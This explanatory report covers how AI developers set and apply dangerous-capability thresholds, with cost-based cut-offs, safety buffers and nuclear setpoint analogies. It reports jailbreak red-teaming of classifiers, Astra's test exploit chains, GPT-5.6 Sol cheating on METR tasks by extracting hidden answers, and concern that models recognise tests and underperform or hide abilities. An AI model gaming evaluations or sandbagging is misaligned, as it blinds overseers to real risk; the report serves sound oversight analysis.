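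The early decision gave Anthropic time to test the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that didn't need them. It paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get past the new classifiers across many questions. This programme and other red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic identified ways to fix the weaknesses.

Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. One limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model's weights. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a lot of bandwidth to copy them quickly, and the company could notice the unusual traffic and block the transfer.

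The threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the classifiers initially blocked only help with biological ones. They could also block legitimate scientific questions by mistake, which is a real drawback if the model turns out not to have needed the classifiers.

### OpenAI's "High" models, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI followed much the same course in biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it announced steps to strengthen safeguards, expand testing and bring in outside experts. The next month it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks for the user, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

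Before OpenAI had a model at the High threshold for cybersecurity, it warned that one was likely. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says*, the company said it was planning "as though each new model" could reach that level. CISO Marketplace (2026), a site for security professionals, reported that chief executive Sam Altman said on January 23, 2026, that OpenAI would reach High "soon". The following month, the company launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High as a precaution.

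A model reaches this threshold if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities without human help. OpenAI then requires security controls and protection against malicious users. Before using the model widely inside the company, it also requires safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. These safeguards apply even if OpenAI never sells the model.

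Treating a model as High protects the public in the same way as concluding that it is High, but it leaves no clear record of when OpenAI's models actually gained the capability. This makes it harder to check later whether the threshold was in the right place or whether the tests gave enough warning.

### Astra, August and September 2026

Astra reached OpenAI's higher threshold about seven months after the GPT-5.3-Codex launch. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* described OpenAI's first announcement, on August 7, as a preliminary assessment, with a final decision still to come.

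| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's judgement of Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | It "cannot rule out" Critical | Paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| August 18 | Astra "may" meet Critical | Kept a significant number of training and evaluation tasks paused until they met the new controls |
| August 28 | No new judgement announced | Restarted a large reinforcement learning run after putting new safety and security requirements in place |
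| September 1 | Astra meets Critical | Announced a forthcoming release with restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities |

The first safeguards preceded the designation, which came 25 days after the first announcement. The capability tests caused only part of the delay in Astra's development, because OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in in July.

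OpenAI's September post describes some of the evidence behind the designation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new version with 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used far less text. It also found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

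Security experts then tested Astra against a browser and an operating system with strong defences. In the browser, it built a chain of attacks that escaped the sandbox (the isolated area where web pages run) and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several vulnerabilities to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra could carry out difficult attacks, but it doesn't establish every part of the Critical definition. The definition requires either working attacks "of all severity levels" on "many" critical systems, or new attack strategies that the model devises and carries out from start to finish, given only a general goal. The published examples cover a small number of systems. OpenAI based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole, so even this designation depended partly on judgement.

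The 25 days also affected which rule applied. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached Critical until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on August 18 it still described the update as future work. If OpenAI had treated its August 7 doubts as equivalent to a Critical designation, a literal reading of the rule would have required it to halt Astra's development until it had specified those safeguards. Instead, it paused the work that did not meet its new controls and allowed some other training and testing to continue.

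By September 1, OpenAI believed its safeguards were sufficient for a release. In its tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers and account monitoring added protection, since a model that complies with even a small share of such requests could still help a persistent attacker.

OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, then expand access for defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Other users would get a more restricted version. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and stop a user's task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity.

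### Gemini 4 Argon, September and October 2026

Google also restricted access to Argon, a model with advanced cyber abilities. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*, Google introduced it on September 30 and gave it first to trusted cyber defenders. The company planned to use early testers' feedback to improve the model's safeguards before releasing it more widely.

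Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes separate assessments against the CCL and the TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also covers independent testing and whether the model recognised it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety on October 13, almost two weeks after the first release.

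Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a detailed newsletter review of these documents, notes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds, and finds many of the scores impossible to interpret. That is a serious problem for a 217-page safety report, because more test results don't help readers much if they can't tell which scores would have changed Google's decision.

### Acting on doubt

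Companies have good reasons to strengthen safeguards before they have proof that a model needs them. Anthropic observes that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer the closer the model is to it. A company that always waited for a firm answer would therefore delay safeguards longest for the models most likely to be dangerous. It can later remove safeguards that prove unnecessary, but it can't undo an attack carried out with the model's help. Adding safeguards early also gives the company time to find faults in them.

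A company can rarely rule out a dangerous capability completely, so "cannot rule out" only works as a trigger if the company also decides which doubts are small enough to ignore. The GovAI reviewer makes this objection to Google's level for stealth and situational awareness, calling the definition "notably vague" because it is unclear which evaluations Google would use to decide whether a model had reached it.

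In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman considers OpenAI's current framework clearly better than the old one but "underspecified". OpenAI doesn't state how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so he thinks the document isn't much of a commitment. He also worries about where OpenAI set its thresholds, especially in cybersecurity.

Neither objection justifies waiting for proof. A company could publish which scores and expert findings would keep it from ruling out that a model has reached a threshold, and which would allow it to remove the safeguards later. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards from Opus 4, but it did not specify what test result would lead it to do so.

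### Who judges the results

In all of these cases, the company that built the model also interpreted the tests and made the final decision. Evidence from outside red-teaming partners influenced Anthropic's view of Opus 4, and OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra. None of these outside groups had the authority to decide that a model had crossed a threshold.

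Anthropic tried a stronger form of outside review later in 2025. In its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) published reviews by its own stress-testing team and by METR. The report used evidence up to August 20 and was final on October 26, five months after the model's release. Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 did not cross the relevant threshold, so its policy did not depend on the report. Outside reviewers could examine Anthropic's reasoning but could not delay the release.

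OpenAI's commitment to internal review may also have become less definite. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group receives the Capabilities Report for every covered model. OpenAI's November 2026 blog post on how it manages risk says that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The wording may just be loose, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to having the group review every decision.

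OpenAI has since proposed requiring companies across the industry to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed a set limit on capabilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report published on December 1, describes the plan by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI has not settled how the limits would be enforced. It would base them partly on perplexity, but outsiders can't verify its published figures because they come from the company's internal code.

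## Where to set the level: late alarms and false alarms

A company that strengthens safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger still has to decide how much doubt it can ignore. That depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Unneeded safeguards might frustrate legitimate biologists for a few months, while failing to add needed ones might allow an attack that kills thousands of people.

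Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat setting the level as a trade-off between false positives and false negatives. They want a larger "margin of safety" where the possible harm is more serious and harder to reverse. They don't give a formula for the margin, but a standard rule from decision theory fits their argument.

### How likely the danger has to be

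Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, given everything the company knows. Let C_false be the loss from strengthening the safeguards on a model that lacks the capability, and let C_miss be the extra harm expected from not strengthening them on a model that has it.

If the company strengthens the safeguards, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p) × C_false. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Strengthening is therefore the better choice when

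p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Solving for p gives the cut-off:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a real danger is as bad as raising a false alarm, the company should act once the danger is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. It should therefore add the safeguards even when it is 98% sure that the model is safe.

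C_miss includes only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they would prevent only half of the total harm, a miss is 49.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the cut-off rises to about 2%.

Each safeguard also has its own cut-off. Suppose extra monitoring costs 1 unit, a pause in development costs 20, and, if the danger is real, either would prevent harm worth 99 units more than it costs. Monitoring is then worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 1%, but a pause only if it is above about 17%. A company can therefore respond to weak evidence of danger with inexpensive safeguards and keep the drastic ones for stronger evidence.

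Some regulators give very large harms more weight than their size alone would suggest. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, where the highest acceptable probability of an accident falls a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths.

### What a test result adds

A capability evaluation changes the probability used in this rule. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so the probability before testing is 10%. The test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones.

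| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Probability that a model with this result is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 90 / 270 = 33% |
| Clean | 10 | 720 | 10 / 730 = 1.4% |

A flagged model is still twice as likely to be safe as dangerous. But with a cut-off of 1%, even a clean result doesn't justify weaker safeguards, because the model has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous.

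This example is close to the boundary. The clean result would be enough if a miss were less than 72 times as bad as a false alarm, if the test caught 93% of dangerous models instead of 90%, or if the probability before the test were 7% instead of 10%. People who agree about a test result can therefore disagree about the safeguards if their assumptions differ slightly.

A second clean result from an unrelated test of the same quality would lower the probability to about 0.2%. But two tests with the same flaw tend to miss the same models, so the second result adds little if testers elicit a model's abilities poorly in both.

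If a company would make the same decision whatever a test showed, it has no reason to wait for the result. It can add the safeguards first, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and then work on a test good enough to justify removing them.

### What "cannot rule out" should mean

"Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger if missing a dangerous model does far more harm than a false alarm. Taken literally, though, it would set the cut-off at a probability of zero and require the strictest safeguards for every model. OpenAI used the phrase about Astra without giving a probability, so it is difficult to tell whether a later decision followed the same standard.

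A company that waits for proof is also implicitly judging how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Acting only when it is 90% sure that a model is dangerous makes sense only if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. That judgment would be very hard to defend for biological weapons.

The cut-off for removing safeguards should usually be lower than the one for adding them. A company can't recover what it spent building a filter, so only the running costs count when it decides whether to remove it. If building the filter made up half of C_false, the cut-off in the example would fall from 1% to about 0.5%.

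### How early the alarm has to sound

Safeguards take time to build, and models keep improving in the meantime. A company therefore needs an early-warning threshold far enough below the capability threshold to cover both the delay and any error in its measurements. Google's alert thresholds have to allow for growth between assessments, but the full safety buffer includes more:

safety buffer = growth rate × (test interval + analysis time + time to build safeguards) + elicitation gap + allowance for noise

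The whole interval between tests counts because a model could pass the early-warning threshold the day after a test. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score testers obtain and the score a more skilled user could get from the same model. Noise is random variation in a score from one run to the next.

In an illustrative case, a capability index rises by 15 points a year. The company tests every six months, takes one month to analyse the results and needs two months to build the safeguards, for a total delay of nine months.

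| Part of the buffer | Growth of 15 points a year | Growth of 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth during nine months | 11.25 | 22.5 |
| Elicitation gap | 2 | 2 |
| Allowance for noise | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Total | about 15 | about 26 |

The noise figure is based on the assumption that random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, under which a score has a 5% chance of falling more than 1.65 points below the true value.

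If growth doubled and the company kept its old buffer of 15 points, the buffer would be about 11 points too small, and safeguards could arrive about four and a half months after a model had passed the capability threshold. The company would still have followed its rules by testing on schedule and responding as quickly as it had promised.

Most of the buffer comes from delay, so reducing the delay shrinks the buffer more than making the test more precise. Monthly tests would cut the buffer from about 15 points to 9. Preparing the safeguards in advance would cut it to about 12, even if tests were run only every six months.

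*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, recommends this kind of preparation. Developers would use scaling laws (observed relationships between a model's size, data and computation and its performance) to predict which thresholds a model will reach. They could then build the safeguards before the final training run. This would also leave less safety work for the period just before release, when commercial pressure to cut corners is strongest. Because the predictions can be wrong, the proposal still recommends measurements throughout training.

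The formula's weakest assumption is steady growth. A new training method could add several months' worth of progress in one release, and a buffer based on average growth would then be too small. A cautious company would base its buffer on the fastest growth it considers plausible.

### How nuclear engineers set their alarms

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem when they choose the temperature or pressure at which a reactor's protection system should act. *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how operators should choose this "trip setpoint". US rules require the system to correct an abnormal situation before the reactor exceeds a safety limit, so the trip setpoint must allow for instrument error.

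Engineers first calculate how the reactor would behave in an accident, then use this to derive an analytical limit, the value at which the protective action has to begin. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2000) bases these limits on "the most severe operating or accident transient" (a transient is a temporary departure from normal conditions). The AI equivalent is to base the trigger level on the fastest plausible growth in capabilities.

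The engineers then subtract an allowance for instrument error. Under the standard the NRC endorses, the estimate for each random error must cover it with 95% probability at a 95% confidence level. If the engineers don't have enough data for this, they have to choose an upper bound and document their reasons. AI companies could use the same rule for elicitation, where good data are scarce.

The standard distinguishes random errors from errors in a known direction. Random errors partly cancel, so engineers can combine them statistically, usually by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Errors in a known direction add up.

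The difference matters when an instrument drifts between calibrations. In an NRC example, an instrument may drift by 0.25% of its range every six months and runs for 24 months between checks. Simple addition gives a total drift of 1%, while the statistical method gives 0.5%. Regulators and industry have debated which to use. The choice is easier for AI models because their capabilities mostly change in one direction, so a company should add up the growth over the whole delay.

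The NRC reports that reactor operators have also made allowances that were too small, which led to operational problems and may have let some plants run outside their permitted values. When operators introduced formal reviews, they found that the settings in their calibration procedures conflicted with the engineering calculations.

The nuclear industry has also objected to margins it considers too wide. In comments on a 2014 draft of the guide, its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, disputed that a setpoint must leave only a 2.5% chance of exceeding the analytical limit. In the AI example, going from a 5% chance to 2.5% would increase the noise allowance from 1.65 points to 1.96. That 0.31-point increase is much smaller than the 11 points that a doubling of growth would add to the buffer.

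AI companies can borrow the method, but they don't have comparable instruments. A thermometer measures the quantity that the safety limit applies to, and engineers can check it against a known reference. Nobody can calibrate a biology benchmark against how many more people could make a weapon with a model's help. AI companies therefore need a buffer that covers errors they can estimate only roughly.

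### Noisy scores

METR's time-horizon measurements give a sense of how large these errors are. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released in late 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range is more than four times the bottom.

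The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, depended even more on how METR scored it. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer to a task. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
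|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

A trigger at 24 hours would have fired under two of these methods but not under METR's standard one. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the standard method put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. Running the tasks more times would narrow the intervals, but it wouldn't settle how to count an attempt in which the model broke the rules.

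Even the standard estimate has an upper end eight times its lower end, a difference of three doublings. If horizons double every four months, the uncertainty in this one measurement is equivalent to a year of progress.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge an unclear result, but the trend helps least in detecting a sudden departure from it, which is when an alarm would be most valuable.

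The review also had limited independence. OpenAI had to approve the post, although METR says it did not change its conclusions in response. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### Saturated tests and models that notice them

A benchmark is saturated when advanced models all score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. The Frontier Model Forum says developers typically respond by creating harder variants or finding new tasks. Until they do, they learn very little from a high score. METR had a related problem with Sol, because an estimate above 270 hours is well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably.

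Some models also recognise that they are being tested. METR observed that Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and had substantial awareness of its situation. Sol's cheating raised its scores, but a model could instead deliberately underperform, and testers might mistake the low score for a lack of ability.

Saturation and underperformance damage a test in different ways. The table below keeps the earlier assumption that 10% of models are dangerous and changes only the quality of the test. The figures are illustrative.

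| Test | Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly flagged | Danger after a flag | Danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 20% | 33% | 1.4% |
| Saturated test | 99% | 95% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Some dangerous models underperform | 50% | 20% | 22% | 6.5% |

The saturated test flags almost everything, so a flag barely changes the initial 10% estimate. Anthropic described a similar situation when its models began to pass most of its quick biology tests. Underperformance mainly makes clean results less reassuring. With a cut-off of 1%, a company should keep its safeguards in all six cases.

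Underperformance could also leave the safety buffer too small for the next model, even if the buffer was large enough for last year's. The formula treats the elicitation gap as fixed, but the gap could grow as models approach the threshold, because more capable models may be better at recognising tests and hiding what they can do.

METR found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, the company would probably also detect worse tendencies. METR would be more worried if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that a conventional test before release cannot settle whether this has happened, since evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

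Better testing can still reduce the gap. Campos and colleagues propose that developers estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities and put at least as much effort into elicitation as a real attacker would, including by giving the model more computing power while it works on an answer. This approach should produce fewer false negatives, though it may not work on a model that is hiding an ability.

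### Were the biology triggers too tight?

Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their biological safeguards in mid-2025 without proof that their models could significantly help a novice. A large laboratory trial that summer offers some evidence on whether they acted too early. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models, which included the Claude Opus 4 series, ran without safety classifiers.

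Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together represented producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

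When Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison they registered in advance.

The trial somewhat supports the view that the triggers were too tight. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it, but the actual benefit was much smaller. Models that outperform experts on written biology tests helped beginners in the laboratory far less than their scores suggested. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

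But so few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance that AI doubled the odds and a 90% chance that it had no effect. If the test has a 5% false-positive rate, a non-significant result should lower the 10% estimate only to about 7%. For a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the estimate should fall to about 3%. Both figures are above a 1% cut-off.

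The participants may also not resemble the people who worry biosecurity experts most. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. A more skilled or persistent user might get more help. But the researchers provided a working laboratory and simplified some tasks, so success in the trial doesn't show that someone could complete a real project alone. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

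Anthropic's threshold also refers to "significantly" helping people, and the trial can't show whether a factor of 1.4 would qualify. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the absolute increase in risk, because the same percentage increase matters much more when the starting risk is high. For biological weapons, that would require estimating how many people would try and how often they would succeed without AI.

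The companies may well have acted before their models provided substantial help to novices. Under the cost rule, that wouldn't make the decision a mistake, because a company with a low cut-off should expect to act early fairly often. The trial also provides little evidence about the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues published it six months after the last session, and expect the models and people's skill in using them to improve.

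### What the mistakes cost

A strict trigger can lead to filters that block legitimate users' research or security work, and delaying a release also delays its benefits. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies tend to set capability thresholds by asking whether a model could cause great harm, without considering how likely that harm is. This can make the thresholds too strict, since attackers may not have access to the model and society may improve its defences.

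Frequent false alarms can also lead staff to treat the next warning as a formality, even when the trigger is working as intended. In the first test example, two out of three flagged models are safe. With a cut-off of 1%, a company could be right to act on a warning that proves false 98 times out of 100.

False alarms also create pressure to redefine the threshold. After each one, people who want to release a model can argue that the company set the level too low, and sometimes they are right. The pressure is probably greatest when the company has no adequate safeguard and would have to halt development. Setting rules in advance for relaxing the safeguards would reduce the pressure. If false alarms end quickly, they do less harm, and the company can act on smaller doubts.

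A trigger set too high can allow irreversible harm, such as deaths in an attack or the theft of a model's weights. If an incident is the first sign that a model was dangerous, engineers have to build and fix safeguards while people are misusing the model.

The public bears most of the harm from a miss, whereas the company bears much of the harm from a false alarm through lost sales and delays. This gives the company a reason to set its cut-off too high. If a miss does society 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, but the company bears only a tenth of the harm from a miss, the company's cut-off is about 9% instead of 1%. The model with a clean test and a 1.4% chance of being dangerous would then look safe enough to release without the extra safeguards. Koessler and colleagues therefore think regulators have both better incentives and more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk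 is acceptable.

### Putting numbers on acceptable risk

Companies could make these judgements easier to check by publishing a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept. Other industries already use such thresholds. US aviation guidance sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. For members of the public near a British nuclear plant, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year is unacceptable, while a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

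Many regulators require operators whose risk falls between two such limits to reduce it until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This resembles giving each AI safeguard its own cut-off. Critics find the standard vague and think it can lead to excessive caution.

Koessler and colleagues propose that AI companies first choose a risk threshold, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and use the result to set the capability threshold. They don't want companies to base decisions on risk estimates alone, because there is little data on past incidents and experts may overlook important dangers. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate separate steps of an attack, so that no single person controls the final number.

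Campos and colleagues go further and connect the acceptable risk to specific measurements. A key risk indicator, such as a test score, signals danger, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. In their fictional example, a model that reaches 60% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, must have a specified level of security to keep the chance of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% per year. The acceptable risk and the capability level together determine how strong the safeguards must be. A developer that can't make them that strong has to pause development.

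Such a rule would let outsiders check whether the alarm should have fired. Justifying the 60% is difficult. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to complete to raise the odds of a particular attack by a given amount, then building the test from those tasks. They acknowledge that these links are still hard to establish. They also want indicators from outside the company, such as a rise in criminals' use of AI, because the danger can grow even if the model's score stays the same.

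Existing frameworks often fall far short of this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates the published documents, gives one developer 0% for both quantitative risk indicators and tracking changes in outside risks. According to METR, xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers. Microsoft argues that its qualitative thresholds are more flexible while the science of risk assessment is young.

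Microsoft has a point, since a precise score on a poor test can give a false sense of security. But a company can keep a qualitative threshold and still publish the numbers behind its decision, including its estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous, the cut-off it used and the size of its safety buffer. Outsiders could then see whether the company had responded to new evidence or only become more willing to take the risk.

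## A threshold on the speed of AI research: Anthropic in 2026

Most of the triggers described so far depend on what a particular model can do. Anthropic also has a threshold for how fast its models improve and how much of that speed comes from using AI to do the research. It declared this threshold met in its stock-market filing of November 10, 2026, one day after judging that its newest released model had not met it.

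Anthropic wants the threshold to detect a feedback loop, which Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* If AI takes over more of the coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner and can do even more of the work. Each round leaves researchers less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor. Researchers call the extreme case, in which AI develops its successors without people, recursive self-improvement. Faster progress also weakens other triggers, because a safety buffer based on last year's rate of progress is too small if that rate doubles.

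### Two ways to meet the threshold

Anthropic's policy, as Zinner quotes it, gives two ways a model can reach the threshold. The first is to be able to do the jobs of all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Testers can check whether a given model meets this condition, as they would with an ordinary capability threshold. The cost condition matters because a model that did the same work at ten times the price probably wouldn't speed up research much.

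The second route is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that Anthropic's models improve as much in one year as they would in two years at a baseline pace. It must be plausible that automating research or engineering, rather than adding staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic must also think that progress is likely to accelerate further if the trend continues, so a single discovery that sped up progress for a year would probably not count.

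Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and with the fastest progress it has sustained for an extended period without such contributions. The second baseline prevents a comparison with an unusually slow year. If Anthropic would expect its models to gain 15 points a year on some index without AI's help, and its best long stretch was 20 points a year, doubling the pace would mean gaining 30 points a year by the first baseline and 40 by the second.

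The threshold applies if Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling. Because expectation counts, the company could act after two fast months if it had good reason to think the next ten would be just as fast. Otherwise, it might have to wait a full year to see whether it had made two years of progress. However, a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than a record of past progress.

### Twice the productivity, less than twice the progress

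The policy distinguishes doubled progress from doubled productivity. A researcher who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for experiments to run and models to train. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. The figures below are illustrations.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up on that share | Overall speed-up |
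|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2x | 2x |
| 60% | 2x | 1.4x |
| 60% | 12x | 2.2x |
| 50% | Unlimited | 2x |

If AI can't help with half of the work, the overall pace can at most double, however good AI becomes at the other half.

This helps explain why two estimates of AI's effect at Anthropic differ so much. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Both figures could be right if the 12-fold gain applies to about 55% of the work that determines progress. Employees may also have overestimated their gains, since the figure came from informal polls and interviews.

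Even a real doubling of all research work might not double progress, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. METR considered a marked acceleration at Anthropic surprising, both for this reason and because progress has depended heavily on growth in computing power.

### What changed in the wording

Anthropic had used a doubling of progress before. Its October 2024 policy set one threshold for AI research, which a model could meet in either of two ways, both different from those in the current policy.

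| | October 2024 edition | Policy in force at the August 2026 Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing researchers | Fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost |
| Faster progress | Two years of average progress in one year, measured by the effective compute of the world's most capable model | Two years of baseline progress in one year, measured across models |
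| Baseline | The average from early 2018 to early 2024 | The expected pace without significant AI contributions, and the fastest sustained pace without them |

Anthropic estimated in 2024 that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of progress in one therefore meant growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, in a year. This gave outsiders a number, but using it required estimating the efficiency of the algorithms behind the world's best model, and a competitor might own that model and keep its algorithms secret. The newer wording lets Anthropic use whatever evidence it has about its own progress.

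The threshold for replacing researchers is now much higher. A model that could do everything an entry-level researcher does might still be far from replacing the whole research staff. The threshold on the pace of research therefore has to cover most of the danger that arises before full automation.

Anthropic's argument in its February 2026 risk report concerned models automating research in any domain, from AI to other sciences. It largely overlooked that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it, and METR criticised it for this. In the August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic listed an updated threshold for automating AI research first among its policy changes since February.

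### A weak argument for a safe model

Anthropic argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can noticeably change the result of a small survey.

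METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. Since the model's release, however, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so.

The second kind of evidence works only in hindsight. If a model has been in use for several months and nobody has automated a field of research with it, that is a decent reason to think it can't. But a new model, or one that only Anthropic's employees can use, would have no such record. METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which change before the overall pace does.

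### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second risk report on August 14, covering February to July 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its products and internal systems. Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but in the passage Zinner quotes, it said leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2".

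Anthropic also tested individual models on research tasks. Scores on these tests help show what a model can do, but they don't measure how much the model speeds up the company's work. A research team can work much faster with a tool that fails half of its hardest tasks if people can quickly spot and discard the failures.

The tests had also become less informative. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's post on the 186-page report, noted that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated. The company rated the risk from automated research as "low", but the blogger thought it did so with noticeably less conviction than before.

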